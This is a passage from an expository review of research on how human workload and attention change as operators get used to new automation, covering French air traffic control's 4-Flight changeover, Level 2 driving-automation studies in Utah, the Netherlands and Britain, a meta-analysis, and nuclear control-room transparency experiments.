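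*Technical modernisation of the French ATM system for en-route control centres* (2022), by DSNA, the French air navigation service, describes the preparations at the first two centres. At Marseille, 350 controllers had 14 days of training each, and at Reims, 250 controllers had 13 days each. The training added up to more than 8,000 working days and at times took up to a quarter of controllers away from their normal duties. Controllers also practised on live traffic, at first at night, when there were few aircraft.

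Reims began using 4-Flight on 5 April 2022 at 70% of its normal capacity, and some flights were diverted through neighbouring centres. It then adjusted the limit for each sector (a block of airspace with its own controllers) according to how complicated the traffic was. A few days earlier, Mumford (2022) had forecast in *Traffic Jam in Europe*, a blog post for flight operators, that capacity would be cut by at least half for two weeks and return to normal by the end of July.

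DSNA declared 4-Flight fully in service at Reims on 14 June, but EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, was still attributing delays there to the system in July. By the following winter, DSNA (2023) reported a 10% gain in capacity in some Reims sectors. Marseille switched to 4-Flight on 6 December 2022, according to DSNA.

The change took longer in Paris. Cohor, which allocates take-off and landing slots at French airports, set out a first period of reduced flights, from 9 January to 14 February 2024, in *4-Flight capacity reduction for CDG, ORY, BVA and LBG* (2023). It planned for about 10% fewer flights than forecast at the region's four large airports on weekdays and 15% fewer at weekends, when skiers' flights add to the traffic overhead. Controllers in Paris then went back to the old system until the autumn.

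Vincent and Russo (2024), in *European Network Operations Plan 2024-2029*, give EUROCONTROL's schedule for the next attempt. The percentages are planned cuts in the number of flights each sector would accept:

| Dates | System in use | Planned cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November to 10 December 2024 | 4-Flight | 22–26% |
| 11 December to 6 January | Old system | Return to full capacity |
| 7 to 19 January 2025 | 4-Flight | 22–26% |
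| 20 January to 11 February | 4-Flight | 15–20% |
| 12 February to 16 March | 4-Flight | About 10% |

FABEC's *Capacity Report* (2024), which covers France and its neighbours, counted 56,922 minutes of delay from the Paris centre in February 2024 and attributed 70% of it to the 4-Flight trial. For November, it counted 102,668 minutes and attributed 98% to the new system.

### What the traffic caps can reveal about workload

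Estimating workload from these caps requires assuming that workload rises in proportion to the number of flights, that managers set the caps only to protect controllers from overload, and that they wanted controllers to work exactly as hard as before. Under those assumptions, a cut of 24% would imply that each flight took 1 / 0.76, or about 1.32, times as much effort on the new system, and the 30% cut at Reims would imply about 1.43 times as much.

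The second assumption is almost certainly wrong. In November 2025, Paris was due to upgrade to a new version of 4-Flight, which required one day of training for each controller. EUROCONTROL (2025) planned to cut traffic by 30% on the day of the upgrade and by 10% on the next two days. The first day's cut was larger than any in the table, although the controllers had far less to learn. For Nicosia's move to a new building, Vincent and Russo list cuts of 10% and then 5%. Managers evidently reduce traffic whenever something might go wrong, so that controllers can cope if the software or equipment fails. DSNA said it started cautiously at Reims to establish both that controllers accepted the system and that the system was robust.

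How long a cap lasts may be a better clue to the effect of learning than its size. The cap for the upgrade at Paris was due to last three days, whereas the original changeover needed months. Learning plausibly accounts for some of the difference, but this is uncertain because engineers are usually still correcting software faults in the same months. Skopje, in North Macedonia, planned to halve its capacity for three days when it introduced a new system in November 2025 and to be back to normal by 5 December, less than two weeks after the switch. It is a small centre that opens at most three sectors, so its controllers may have had an easier job to relearn.

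Planners drew up the schedule for lifting the Paris caps in advance, with reviews every six weeks, so it shows how quickly they expected things to improve rather than how quickly controllers learned. They also planned to start again at 22–26% in January, after five weeks of live use and a Christmas break, perhaps because they expected controllers to get rusty or perhaps just to be careful.

A centre can also lose capacity without anyone's job getting harder. While controllers at Brest trained for 4-Flight, the centre planned to open one or two fewer sectors on weekdays because some staff would be in the classroom. Each remaining sector would accept as many flights as before.

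The traffic caps would complicate any attempt to measure workload during the changeover. If Paris controllers had rated their workload as normal in November 2024, 4-Flight might have been no harder to use, or it might have been much harder and the lighter traffic made up for it. The delays don't show which explanation is right, because they reflect how many flights the centre held back to keep its controllers from being overloaded.

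Balfe and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every signaller the same trains each time, but their signallers had learned the software years before. To measure the transition, researchers would need controllers to rate their workload at the same level of traffic on the old system, in their first week on the new one, and some months later. A simulator would allow this even while managers were limiting real traffic, and would keep faults in the live software from distorting the ratings.

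## Thirty commuters before and after six weeks with a partly automated car

Psychologists at the University of Utah ran roughly this kind of experiment with cars. They measured drivers' workload with and without automation on the same roads, first when the drivers were new to the system and again after six to eight weeks of commuting with it. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) report the results in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, written for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity.

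The cars had partial driving automation (Level 2), which steers and controls the speed. The driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment, much like Bainbridge's plant operators but with far less time to react.

The 30 drivers were aged 18 to 55. None had used Level 2 automation before, and all commuted by highway for at least 40 minutes a day. Eight drove a Tesla Model S, six a Tesla Model 3, nine a Volvo XC90, six a Nissan Rogue and one a Cadillac CT6, too few of each to compare the cars. Before the first test they had 90 minutes of training, the last 30 on the road.

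On each test day, the commuters drove two highways out of Salt Lake City. I-15 is straight and busy, with five lanes each way and an average speed limit of 75 mph. I-80 winds up into the mountains, with two or three lanes each way and an average limit of 60 mph. On each highway, they drove one direction by hand and the other with the automation on, and the researchers varied the order.

During every drive they also did a detection response task, with a buzzer on the forearm and a button on one finger. The researchers recorded an EEG, and one of them sat in the car to look after the equipment. The drivers then took the cars home, commuted in them, and came back to repeat the whole day.

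These are the average response times in milliseconds (ms):

| Road and test day | By hand | Automated | Extra time with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight highway, before | 431 | 476 | 45 |
| Straight highway, after | 419 | 439 | 20 |
| Mountain highway, before | 435 | 483 | 48 |
| Mountain highway, after | 434 | 479 | 45 |

Responses were slower with automation in all four comparisons. The usual interpretation is that supervising the car took more mental capacity than steering it. The same drivers averaged 354 ms in a parked car. At first, driving the straight highway by hand added about 77 ms to that, and automation added another 45 ms. After about six weeks, the extra time with automation had fallen by more than half on the straight highway but had hardly changed in the mountains.

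### Separating practice with the car from practice with the button

On the straight highway, automated response times fell by 37 ms, but some of that may have had nothing to do with automation. By the second test day the drivers had already responded to about 800 buzzes on the road, and they knew the car, the route and the routine. This experience should help them just as much when they steer for themselves. Subtracting the improvement in manual driving therefore removes it:

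(476 − 439) − (431 − 419) = 37 − 12 = 25 ms

The same sum for the mountain highway is (483 − 479) − (435 − 434), or 3 ms.

The subtraction assumes that general practice shortens responses by the same number of milliseconds in both modes. If it shortens them by the same percentage instead, it accounts for 13 ms of the improvement with automation rather than 12. Responses were slowest with automation in the mountains, and there they improved by only 4 ms. That improvement should have been the largest if practice with the button helped most when drivers had the least capacity to spare, which would have affected the subtraction more.

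The manual drives also give a rough idea of how much these averages vary by chance. Practice with the button should help about equally on both roads, but manual times fell by 12 ms on one and 1 ms on the other. If differences of about 11 ms can arise for no obvious reason, 25 ms is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence.

### How far to trust the improvement

The effects look very small when expressed as Cohen's d, which divides a difference between averages by the spread of the data. Values around 0.2 conventionally count as small, and Strayer and colleagues give 0.17 for automation and 0.06 for the overall change between the two test days. These values are low partly because the spread, about 235 ms, is that of single button presses. One person may respond to one buzz in 300 ms and to the next in 600 ms. A single press is therefore almost no help in telling whether the automation was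 on, but an average over 200 presses can still be informative.

The statistical model is a bigger problem. It had a random intercept for each driver, which allowed some people to be generally faster than others, but no random slopes. It therefore assumed that automation and practice affected everyone equally, although some drivers presumably got used to the car much sooner than others.

The strength of the reported results also implies that the model adjusted for each driver's general speed but otherwise treated about 56,000 single presses as independent evidence. Because all the presses in one drive share the same traffic, weather and mood, the amount of independent evidence about practice is much closer to 30 drivers than to 56,000 presses. The model therefore overstates how certain the results are.

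The paper reported p < 0.001 for the finding that times fell more with automation than by hand, and p = 0.02 for this difference depending on the road. The second result could easily disappear in a stricter analysis. A safer approach would be to calculate how much each driver's extra time fell and test whether those 30 numbers were reliably above zero.

The missed buzzes only partly support this. Drivers missed 3% to 6% of them with automation and 2% to 4% when driving by hand, a statistically significant difference. The miss rate did not change significantly with practice, and on the mountain highway drivers missed 6% with automation on both test days.

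The EEG showed no significant effect of either automation or practice. The researchers looked at theta rhythms at the front of the head, which tend to strengthen with mental effort, and alpha rhythms further back, which weaken when people attend to what they see. The lack of an effect is weak evidence against what the response times suggest, because the EEG analysis used one average per drive, fewer than 230 in all, and the alpha rhythm did not even reliably distinguish driving from sitting in a parked car. Still, the only evidence for the improvement comes from the button task.

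An earlier experiment by the same group raises doubts about the starting point. *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) reports that drivers new to Level 2 automation drove the same two highways in four different cars. Their response times averaged 474 ms when driving by hand and 486 ms with automation, a difference of 11 ms before rounding. The researchers called this statistically significant but not meaningful. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), which appears to analyse the same experiment, reports no significant difference in response time among 71 drivers.

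The gap for newcomers was therefore about four times as large in the later study. Even after six weeks' practice, the commuters' 20 ms gap on the straight highway was larger than the beginners' gap in the earlier study. On the mountain highway, the gap started just as large and stayed there. This counts against the possibility that unusually slow responses under automation on the first test day explain some of the later fall on the straight highway. Results from other groups also vary, and *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pools them.

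The study tested drivers on only two days, so nobody can tell whether the improvement came in the first week or built up slowly, or whether it would have continued. The study also had no comparison group that commuted in the same cars for six weeks without using the automation.

### More skilled or less attentive

The researchers describe the fall, if it is real, in two quite different ways. McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) concluded in *This Is Your Brain on Autopilot 2.0*, published in *Human Factors*, that practice had reduced drivers' workload on the simpler road. The researchers say this in the AAA report too, but there they also describe the same result as "a significant decrease in attention paid to the driving task".

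The button task cannot distinguish lower workload, which sounds like good news, from less attention, which sounds dangerous. A new driver might check the car's position in its lane ten times a minute and look at the dashboard five times a minute to see whether the system is still on. Six weeks later, the driver might make the same checks with less effort, because the symbols are familiar and the car's small steering corrections are no longer alarming, or might make only half as many checks. Responses to the buzz would get faster in both cases.

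The difference between the roads fits either explanation. If Schneider and Shiffrin were right about consistency, drivers should gain skill faster on a straight road, where the car behaves more predictably than in mountain bends. But drivers would also be most tempted to stop watching on a straight road.

Some of the fall may simply reflect drivers becoming less nervous. In the 2020 study, newcomers rated themselves slightly more nervous with automation than without it, at 1.86 against 1.68 on a five-point scale. Tensing up whenever the car steers itself uses mental capacity but does little for safety, and a driver can stop doing it without becoming more skilled or careless.

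The response times count against the most worrying interpretation. Even on the second test day, drivers responded more slowly with automation than without it on both roads. If slower responses mean more attention to driving, drivers were still giving the automated car more attention than a car they steered themselves. A driver deep in thought should also notice the buzz later, not sooner. The capacity that practice freed therefore seems to have remained available, at least while a researcher was in the car.

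Lohani and colleagues note that drowsiness also slows responses, so underload could still explain part of the remaining delay of 20 to 45 ms. But in questionnaires every two weeks, the commuters tended to disagree that the automation made them bored and sleepy, and their answers did not change over the study.

### The daily commute, on camera

The commutes are a better guide to what drivers do when nobody is sitting beside them. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, filmed the same 30 people. On one randomly chosen day each week, the drivers had to leave the automation off. The researchers compared that day with another from the same week with similar weather, when drivers could use the automation as they liked. They analysed 297 hours of highway driving. On their first pass through each video, they taped over the part of the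 screen that showed whether the automation was on, so that knowing this could not influence what they recorded.

| Week | Drivers filmed | Warnings per minute | Time spent texting | Time spent using a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0.21 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 30 | 0.13 | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.22 | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 28 | 0.23 | 4.2% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 27 | 0.37 | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| 6 | 22 | 0.36 | 4.6% | 9.4% |
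| 7 | 17 | 0.20 | 5.3% | 14.5% |
| 8 or later | 12 | 0.26 | 4.9% | 13.2% |

The cars' warnings are the study's most direct sign of disengagement. The Teslas, Volvos and Nissans warned drivers who put too little pressure on the steering wheel, and the Cadillac warned drivers who looked away from the road. Warnings became significantly more frequent over the study, from about one every five minutes in the first week to nearly one every three minutes in the fifth and sixth.

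But the increase was not steady. By the seventh week the rate had returned to its starting level, although only 17 drivers were left, and they may not have been typical. Also, almost half the drivers had Teslas, and the researchers usually counted a Tesla's warning twice, once for the message and once for the flashing light that followed.

It is also hard to know whether a steering-wheel warning means a driver was inattentive. Some drivers rarely or never got one, while others got several in a few minutes and treated them as a nuisance to silence with a light push on the wheel. These drivers may have stopped watching the road, or they may have been watching it with their hands off the wheel because they had learned that nothing much happens until the second warning.

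Phone use and other side tasks increased too. Cooper and colleagues point out that drivers hardly texted in the first week and that texting was roughly stable afterwards. The drivers may have been more careful at first because of the cameras. More importantly, side tasks also increased on the days when drivers had to leave the automation off. One table gives p = 0.03 for a difference between conditions in how the total grew, but this is probably a misprint, because the test statistic beside it, 1.18, is much too small for that p-value. The drivers seem to have become more relaxed in the borrowed cars whether or not the cars were steering themselves.

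The days without automation also help to show whether automation increased phone use. On ordinary days, drivers used a phone for 11.2% of the time with the automation on and 8.4% of the time when they had chosen to drive by hand. Automation may not have caused this difference, because drivers were less likely to turn it on in heavy traffic or bad weather, when they were probably also less likely to pick up a phone.

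A rough calculation avoids this problem by comparing whole days. The automation was on for 124 of the 161 hours filmed on ordinary days, or 77% of the time. Average phone use on those days was therefore about

0.77 × 11.2% + 0.23 × 8.4% = 10.6%

It was 10.4% on the days without automation. Having automation available seems to have affected when drivers used their phones much more than how long they used them.

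### What the drivers said about their attention

Twenty drivers completed all four of the fortnightly questionnaires, on which 1 meant complete disagreement and 5 complete agreement:

| Statement about driving with the automation on | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| I do more things unrelated to driving | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| I am not comfortable unless I monitor the system closely | 3.70 | 3.30 |
| I am totally focused on the road | 3.90 | 4.10 |
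| I tend to let my thoughts wander | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| The system reduces the stress of driving | 2.85 | 3.50 |

The first two rows suggest that drivers became less engaged, but the third suggests the opposite. All three changes were statistically significant. Perhaps drivers felt they could do more things besides driving and still concentrate on the road, or did not want to admit to researchers that they had stopped concentrating.

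Strayer and colleagues write in their summary that drivers became increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander, but drivers' answers to the question about wandering thoughts did not change. In a separate questionnaire at the end of the study, 69% agreed that their minds tended to wander with the automation on. Commuters' minds also wander in ordinary cars, and nobody asked these drivers the same question about driving by hand, so the 69% does not show that automation increased mind wandering.

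These answers suggest that having a researcher in the car matters. The newcomers whom Lohani and colleagues questioned had used the automation only with a research assistant beside them. They tended to disagree that it had allowed them to think and daydream, with an average of 2.61 on the same five-point scale. The commuters scored 3.30 on wandering thoughts shortly after they took the cars home. The wording and the people were different, so this is only a hint, but drivers may have been more attentive on the test days than on their own.

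### The Insurance Institute's four-week trials

Field trials by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, give stronger evidence of disengagement. In one, reported in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and the distance to the car in front, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in the centre of its lane.

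Compared with driving by hand, the volunteers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone the longer they used Pilot Assist. With adaptive cruise control alone, they did these things about as often as when driving by hand, or less often. Getting used to the car and the recording equipment should have changed their behaviour with cruise control too, so the automated steering is a more likely cause.

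In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) applied the same analysis to groups of ten, ten and nine people. In the last two weeks, drivers were again more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand. Two of the groups behaved this way with Pilot Assist more than they had in the first two weeks. The third group did so often from the start, perhaps because much of their driving was on roads where the system worked well.

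These results conflict with the Utah videos, in which side tasks increased with and without automation. Strayer and colleagues acknowledge that the Utah drivers had much more training than most people get when they buy such a car, which may explain the difference. The way the studies made their comparisons could also matter. If the Insurance Institute's volunteers chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, they probably chose easier stretches of road, which would exaggerate the gap between automated and manual driving. Their choice of road would not so easily explain why the gap grew over four weeks.

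The trials were small, and a driver with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road. Because the trials recorded behaviour but not workload, they cannot show that disengagement caused the faster responses in Utah. But they make it harder to assume that drivers who find the automation less demanding after a few weeks have simply become better at supervising it.

Drivers could be doing both. Someone who has learned that the system copes well on straight roads can reasonably check it less often there and save their effort for the bends. Cooper and colleagues take a similar view and call the change in behaviour "functional". In their videos, drivers had the automation on for about 73% of the time in good conditions, but only 61% when there were two or more difficulties, such as slow traffic and roadworks. The test days also fit this view, because drivers' workload with the automation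 hardly fell on the mountain highway.

Checking less often is safe only if drivers can cope when the system fails on a road where it has always worked. A few weeks of trouble-free commuting give them no practice at that, and the Utah researchers did not test it. They could have staged a failure on a closed track, once when the drivers were new to the car and once after they had commuted in it. Drivers should take over faster the second time if they had become more skilled, and more slowly if they had stopped paying attention.

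## Tesla drivers with and without experience of Autopilot

The Utah researchers waited six weeks for their drivers to gain experience. It is quicker to compare people who already have experience with people who don't. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019) made this comparison on Dutch highways with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*.

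Eight experienced drivers came from a Tesla owners' forum. Seven of them used Autopilot every day, and the eighth had covered 10,000 km with it. Another eight drivers had never used driving automation, not even adaptive cruise control. All 16 drove the same rented Model S on two roads, by hand and with Autopilot. The busy road was the Amsterdam ring, where traffic constantly joins and leaves. The quiet road was a straight highway between two towns, where drivers usually ended up behind a lorry.

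Each of the four drives lasted about ten minutes, and the order was random. In the second half of each drive, a tone sounded every three to five seconds and the driver pressed a button strapped to one finger. Drivers then filled in a Raw TLX, scored here from 0 to 100. Some data were missing, so the ratings come from 15 people and the response times from 14.

| Group and road | Rating, by hand | Rating, Autopilot | Response time, by hand | Response time, Autopilot |
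|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, busy road | 48.3 | 24.3 | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Experienced, quiet road | 32.0 | 10.2 | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| New, busy road | 42.6 | 42.9 | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| New, quiet road | 29.6 | 24.7 | 420 ms | 451 ms |

The experienced drivers rated their workload about 23 points lower with Autopilot than without it. The new drivers' ratings fell by only about 2 points, which could easily be chance. But drivers took 38 ms longer on average to respond to the tone with Autopilot, which suggests that their workload had gone up. They took about 64 ms longer on the busy road and 13 ms longer on the quiet one. In busy traffic, the experienced drivers rated their workload only half as high with Autopilot, yet took 57 ms longer to respond.

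According to the international standard for this side task, driving by hand slows responses by about 52 ms compared with not driving. On the busy road, supervising Autopilot slowed them by roughly as much again.

The sample was small, but Stapel and colleagues analysed one average per driver for each drive, which avoided the Utah study's mistake of treating every button press as independent evidence. The overall slowing was still statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the larger effect in busy traffic was not quite significant (p = 0.065).

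Drivers could also have responded more slowly because they had too little to do (underload). Biondi (2018), who led a test of 22 people driving with Autopilot, interpreted their poorer performance on a similar task as a sign of lower workload. That explanation does not fit the Dutch results well. Drivers did not rate themselves sleepier with Autopilot, and their responses did not slow down as the session went on. Above all, the slowing was greatest in heavy traffic, where boredom is least likely.

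The effect may not normally be this large. When Lohani and colleagues tested a larger group of newcomers in Utah, Autopilot slowed responses in the Tesla by about 13 ms for younger drivers and 10 ms for older ones. The Dutch newcomers slowed by 72 and 31 ms on the two roads. Autopilot may have needed closer supervision on the Amsterdam ring than on an American interstate. The Dutch study also had only eight newcomers, so a few unusually slow people could have inflated its figures.

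### How work can feel lighter while responses get slower

Ratings may have fallen partly because Autopilot takes over the steering and pedals, which reduces physical effort. This can't explain the whole fall, because the experienced drivers' ratings fell on all six scales, including mental demand.

Supervising may take up attention without feeling like effort, just as someone absorbed in a film is slow to notice a ringing phone but wouldn't call the film hard work. Correcting the car's drift constantly reminds drivers who steer by hand that they are working. Drivers who watch the car steer itself get very little of this feedback, so they may underestimate how much attention they are paying.

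Stapel and colleagues suggest two explanations. Supervising the car might demand more than steering it, without experienced users noticing. Or it might demand no more than steering, but drivers might give it more attention than they realise. The second seems quite likely in this experiment, because the researchers repeatedly told drivers to stay attentive and a safety instructor sat beside them. Drivers may therefore have responded more slowly because they were supervising Autopilot properly, which they might not do when alone.

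The ratings could also be misleading. Forum members who have bought a Tesla presumably like it, and Stapel and colleagues acknowledge that the owners may have used the workload scale to express general satisfaction. The owners also rated manual driving as harder than the newcomers did, with averages of 40.2 and 36.1 over the two roads. Autopilot lowered the owners' ratings by 20.6 points more than the newcomers', and the 4.1-point difference in the manual ratings accounts for about a fifth of that.

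Worry may explain much of the remaining difference. The owners' trust in the automation averaged 85 out of 100, and the newcomers' averaged 68. For a newcomer, the strain of letting an unfamiliar car steer itself through Amsterdam's traffic might cancel out the relief of not steering. Stapel and colleagues point out that newcomers in driving simulators, where nobody can get hurt, usually report about the same drop in workload with automation as the owners did on the road. If worry explains the difference, new users mainly need to gain confidence before the work feels easier, and they could do that without getting any better at supervising.

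Random error in the side task is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement, because Lohani reports good to excellent reliability for behavioural, bodily and brain measures during Level 2 driving on real roads in *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles*. A reliable measure can still disagree with the others if it responds to something different.

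The gap matters for safety because drivers decide what else to do based on how busy they feel. An owner who rates the workload of a drive at 10 out of 100 may conclude that they can easily handle a phone call or a message. But the response times on the busy road suggest that owners had less spare capacity with Autopilot than when driving by hand.

### Why experience may not explain the difference

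The newcomers and the owners were separate groups that differed in more than experience, so comparing them doesn't establish that workload ratings fall with practice. The owners had chosen to buy the car and to discuss it online. Anyone who found Autopilot exhausting and stopped using it would not have joined the experienced group. The owners might therefore have reported the same relief on their first day with Autopilot.

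The owners also drove more, averaging 26,500 km a year compared with 15,000 for the newcomers. They already knew how a Model S handles, whereas the newcomers had to get used to the car as well as the automation. One of the experienced drivers was the study's safety instructor, who had watched eight other people take part before taking a turn. Another left the cruise control on during part of a drive that was supposed to be manual. With only seven or eight people in a group, one unusual driver can noticeably change the average.

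Comparing each driver with and without Autopilot removes many of these problems, because someone who is generally slow to press a button is slow in both drives. The problems remain when comparing experienced drivers with new ones. The six experienced drivers' response times on the busy road with Autopilot had a standard deviation of 212 ms, so the standard error of their average, a measure of how far it is likely to be out by chance, was about 212 / √6, or 87 ms. The difference between the experienced and new drivers in that condition was only 16 ms, which could easily be due to chance.

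The same caution applies to the only case in which Autopilot didn't slow responses, that of experienced drivers on the quiet road. Stapel and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how much Autopilot slowed them, on either road or overall. Still, the case resembles the Utah result, in which practice helped on the straight highway but hardly at all in the mountains. That is a reason to repeat the experiment with more people, preferably by testing buyers before they get their cars and again some months later.

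### Settling in during the first hour

Workload can also change within a single outing. In *Acclimatizing to automation*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019) tested nine employees of a large car company on British motorways. All had advanced driver training and knew other driver-assistance systems, but none had used Autopilot. They followed another car for about 32 minutes, stopped to fill in questionnaires, and then followed it back. On one drive they also pressed a button at every bridge, which barely affected their ratings.

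Their average workload was 19 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell from 21 on the first drive to 16 on the second, while average heart rate fell from 71.1 to 66.4 beats per minute. The low ratings are unsurprising for trained drivers who had a car to follow and averaged 86 km/h on roads with a limit of 112.

Heikoop and colleagues reported no significance tests because the group was so small, but they published every driver's results, so a rough check is possible. Heart rate fell in eight of the nine drivers. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight drivers would change in the same direction only about 4% of the time. Workload ratings fell in six drivers, rose in two and stayed the same in one. On the same assumption, an imbalance at least that large among the eight drivers whose ratings changed would occur about 29% of the time. Three drivers accounted for most of the drop in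 the average rating. The fall in heart rate is therefore fairly convincing, but the fall in felt workload is much less convincing.

Neither fall shows that Autopilot became easier to use. Nobody drove the route by hand, so there is no way to separate that effect from drivers getting used to the test conditions. They began the first leg in an unfamiliar car, with electrodes on their chests and a safety driver beside them, and by the second leg all of this was familiar. Heikoop and colleagues note that heart rate also falls during long drives without automation.

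The Dutch experiment provides weak evidence that novelty was involved. The newcomers' heart rates fell by about two beats per minute for each hour of the session, while the experienced drivers' hardly changed. But the newcomers did not respond to the tone faster over time, so they may have been calming down without gaining spare capacity.

Settling in over an hour is different from learning over weeks. A nervous driver may relax after 20 minutes and be just as nervous the next morning, whereas a driver who has learned which situations the car handles badly should still know them on the next drive. Researchers could separate the two by testing people on several days and comparing the first ten minutes of each day's drive. They would also have to allow for fatigue, which has the opposite effect to settling in. Vasta and Biondi describe three studies in which responses slowed more during a long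 drive with automation than during a long drive by hand.

They contrast these results with the faster responses of the Utah commuters, which they mistakenly describe as coming late in an automated drive. The Utah researchers compared two days at least six weeks apart. The results don't contradict each other, since the same driver could easily become quicker over six weeks and still tire within each hour.

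### Pooling studies that disagree

Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads and half in simulators. They converted ratings, response times and bodily signals to a standardised effect similar to Cohen's d, on which 0.5 counts as medium. Positive numbers mean that workload was higher when people drove by hand than when they used Level 2 automation.

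| Type of workload measure | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.226 | −0.038 to 0.489 |
| Bodily signals | −0.028 | −0.171 to 0.115 |
| Behaviour, mostly detection response tasks | −0.132 | −0.242 to −0.022 |
| All measures together | 0.039 | −0.076 to 0.154 |

The overall effect is close to zero, and its interval is narrow enough that a large average difference is unlikely. If NASA-TLX scores had a spread of 20 points, for instance, the estimated difference would be less than one point, with an interval from about 1.5 points higher with automation to 3 points higher by hand. Vasta and Biondi conclude that workload is probably similar when driving by hand and with Level 2 automation.

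The simple average of the first three rows is 0.02, but it combines results that point in opposite directions. Automation appears to lower workload in ratings, although the evidence is not conclusive, and to raise it slightly in behavioural measures. Stapel and colleagues found the same disagreement within a single group, the experienced drivers, whose workload ratings fell a lot while their response times rose. Averaging those two results and reporting no change would be misleading.

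The ratings also differ between studies. Kim, Revell and colleagues (2023), in *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, tested three Level 2 cars on public roads and found higher workload ratings with the automation on. They had only eight drivers and advised caution, but their result is the opposite of what the Dutch owners reported. Meta-analyses commonly use a statistic called Q to measure how much results differ from one another. For the ratings, Q was 77, whereas chance alone would give about 16.

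When results vary this much, the average depends heavily on who takes part. In Stapel and colleagues' study, Autopilot lowered workload ratings by 12.6 points across all drivers, but by 23 points among owners and 2 points among newcomers. With more owners in the sample, the overall benefit would have looked larger.

Vasta and Biondi found that having an extra task might explain some of the variation in ratings. Ratings were clearly higher for driving by hand in studies that gave drivers another task in both modes, with an effect of 0.578, but the effect was only 0.059 in studies that didn't. Automation may feel most helpful when drivers have another use for the attention or the hands it frees. They looked for this explanation after seeing how much the ratings varied, and only five studies included an extra task, so it needs a direct test.

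The behavioural result is more consistent from study to study, but it is small, and only two of the eight studies, the Dutch study and the Utah commuter study, found a significant effect on their own. Among the bodily signals, Vasta and Biondi describe stronger alpha rhythms in the EEG as a sign of greater workload, whereas the Utah researchers expected alpha to weaken as drivers paid more attention. If this reversed the sign of some EEG results, the pooled figure for bodily signals could be slightly wrong.

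### Where drivers look

The evidence on where drivers look is clearer. With automation on, drivers looked at the road less and elsewhere more, a medium-sized effect of −0.513 with an interval from −0.733 to −0.294. They looked more at the instrument panel, where they may have been checking the automation as part of supervising it, but they also looked more at other places away from the road.

Drivers also did more side tasks with automation. The overall effect was −0.281, but it depended on the three simulator samples, where it was −0.756. On real roads it was only −0.109, and the interval included zero. People may be more willing to pick up a phone when they can't crash, or when an experimenter has invited them to. The Insurance Institute's trials suggest that drivers on real roads may take some weeks to start doing side tasks much more, which a short experiment would miss.

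The extra glances may help explain why workload hardly changes on average. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers become bored and look for other things to do, which brings their workload back up. If so, automation would lower the demands of driving without lowering the total demands on the driver. This is plausible but hard to confirm from these studies, because almost all the road experiments put a researcher in the car and many restricted what drivers could do.

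In a more recent road study, *The distraction potential of driving a partially automated vehicle*, Biondi, Sahoo and Jajo (2025) had people drive a Tesla towards and through roadworks, by hand and with Autopilot. They found no difference in workload between the two modes, but drivers looked at the touchscreen more with Autopilot on, even among the roadworks, where they might have been expected to watch the road more closely.

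The finding on workload is hard to interpret, because Biondi and colleagues also found no difference in workload between the roadworks and the open road. Either the roadworks were no harder to drive through, or the measures were too insensitive to detect the extra difficulty. Insensitive measures could also have missed an effect of Autopilot.

Tesla's software has also improved since the Dutch and British experiments. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026) describes a 1,000-mile evaluation in which the firm AMCI Testing found dramatic improvements in how the current system controls the car. AMCI also judged that smooth driving in good conditions makes drivers less vigilant, so they fail to step in when the system makes a sudden error. AMCI did not measure workload, but its concern fits the Dutch results. A smoother system should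 make supervision feel even easier, but drivers must still watch just as closely for errors, which are now rarer and harder to anticipate.

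## Nuclear operators shown what the automation is doing

Operators in a nuclear control room see the plant only as readings on screens, whereas drivers supervising Autopilot can look through the windscreen and judge whether the car is steering sensibly. Automatic devices also control the same pumps and valves as the operators. When a valve opens, the screen may not show whether a colleague, a machine or a fault opened it.

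Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway have tested whether the work gets easier when the screen shows what the automation is doing. According to IFE, the energy research institute that runs the project's laboratory, professional crews operate a complete simulated plant while researchers watch from a gallery. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three such experiments with licensed crews. Participants like these are rare in research on transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covers 17 studies, 12 of which used people without expertise in the task, typically students or local residents.

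The first two experiments concerned small automatic devices that each look after one part of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe five kinds:

- controllers, which regulate something such as a temperature or pressure;
- limitations, which keep a reading within its normal operating range;
- protections, which do the same for values that are critical to safety;
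- interlocks, which block actions that would be dangerous at that moment;
- programs, which switch a group of components on or off in a fixed order.

### Showing and announcing what the devices did

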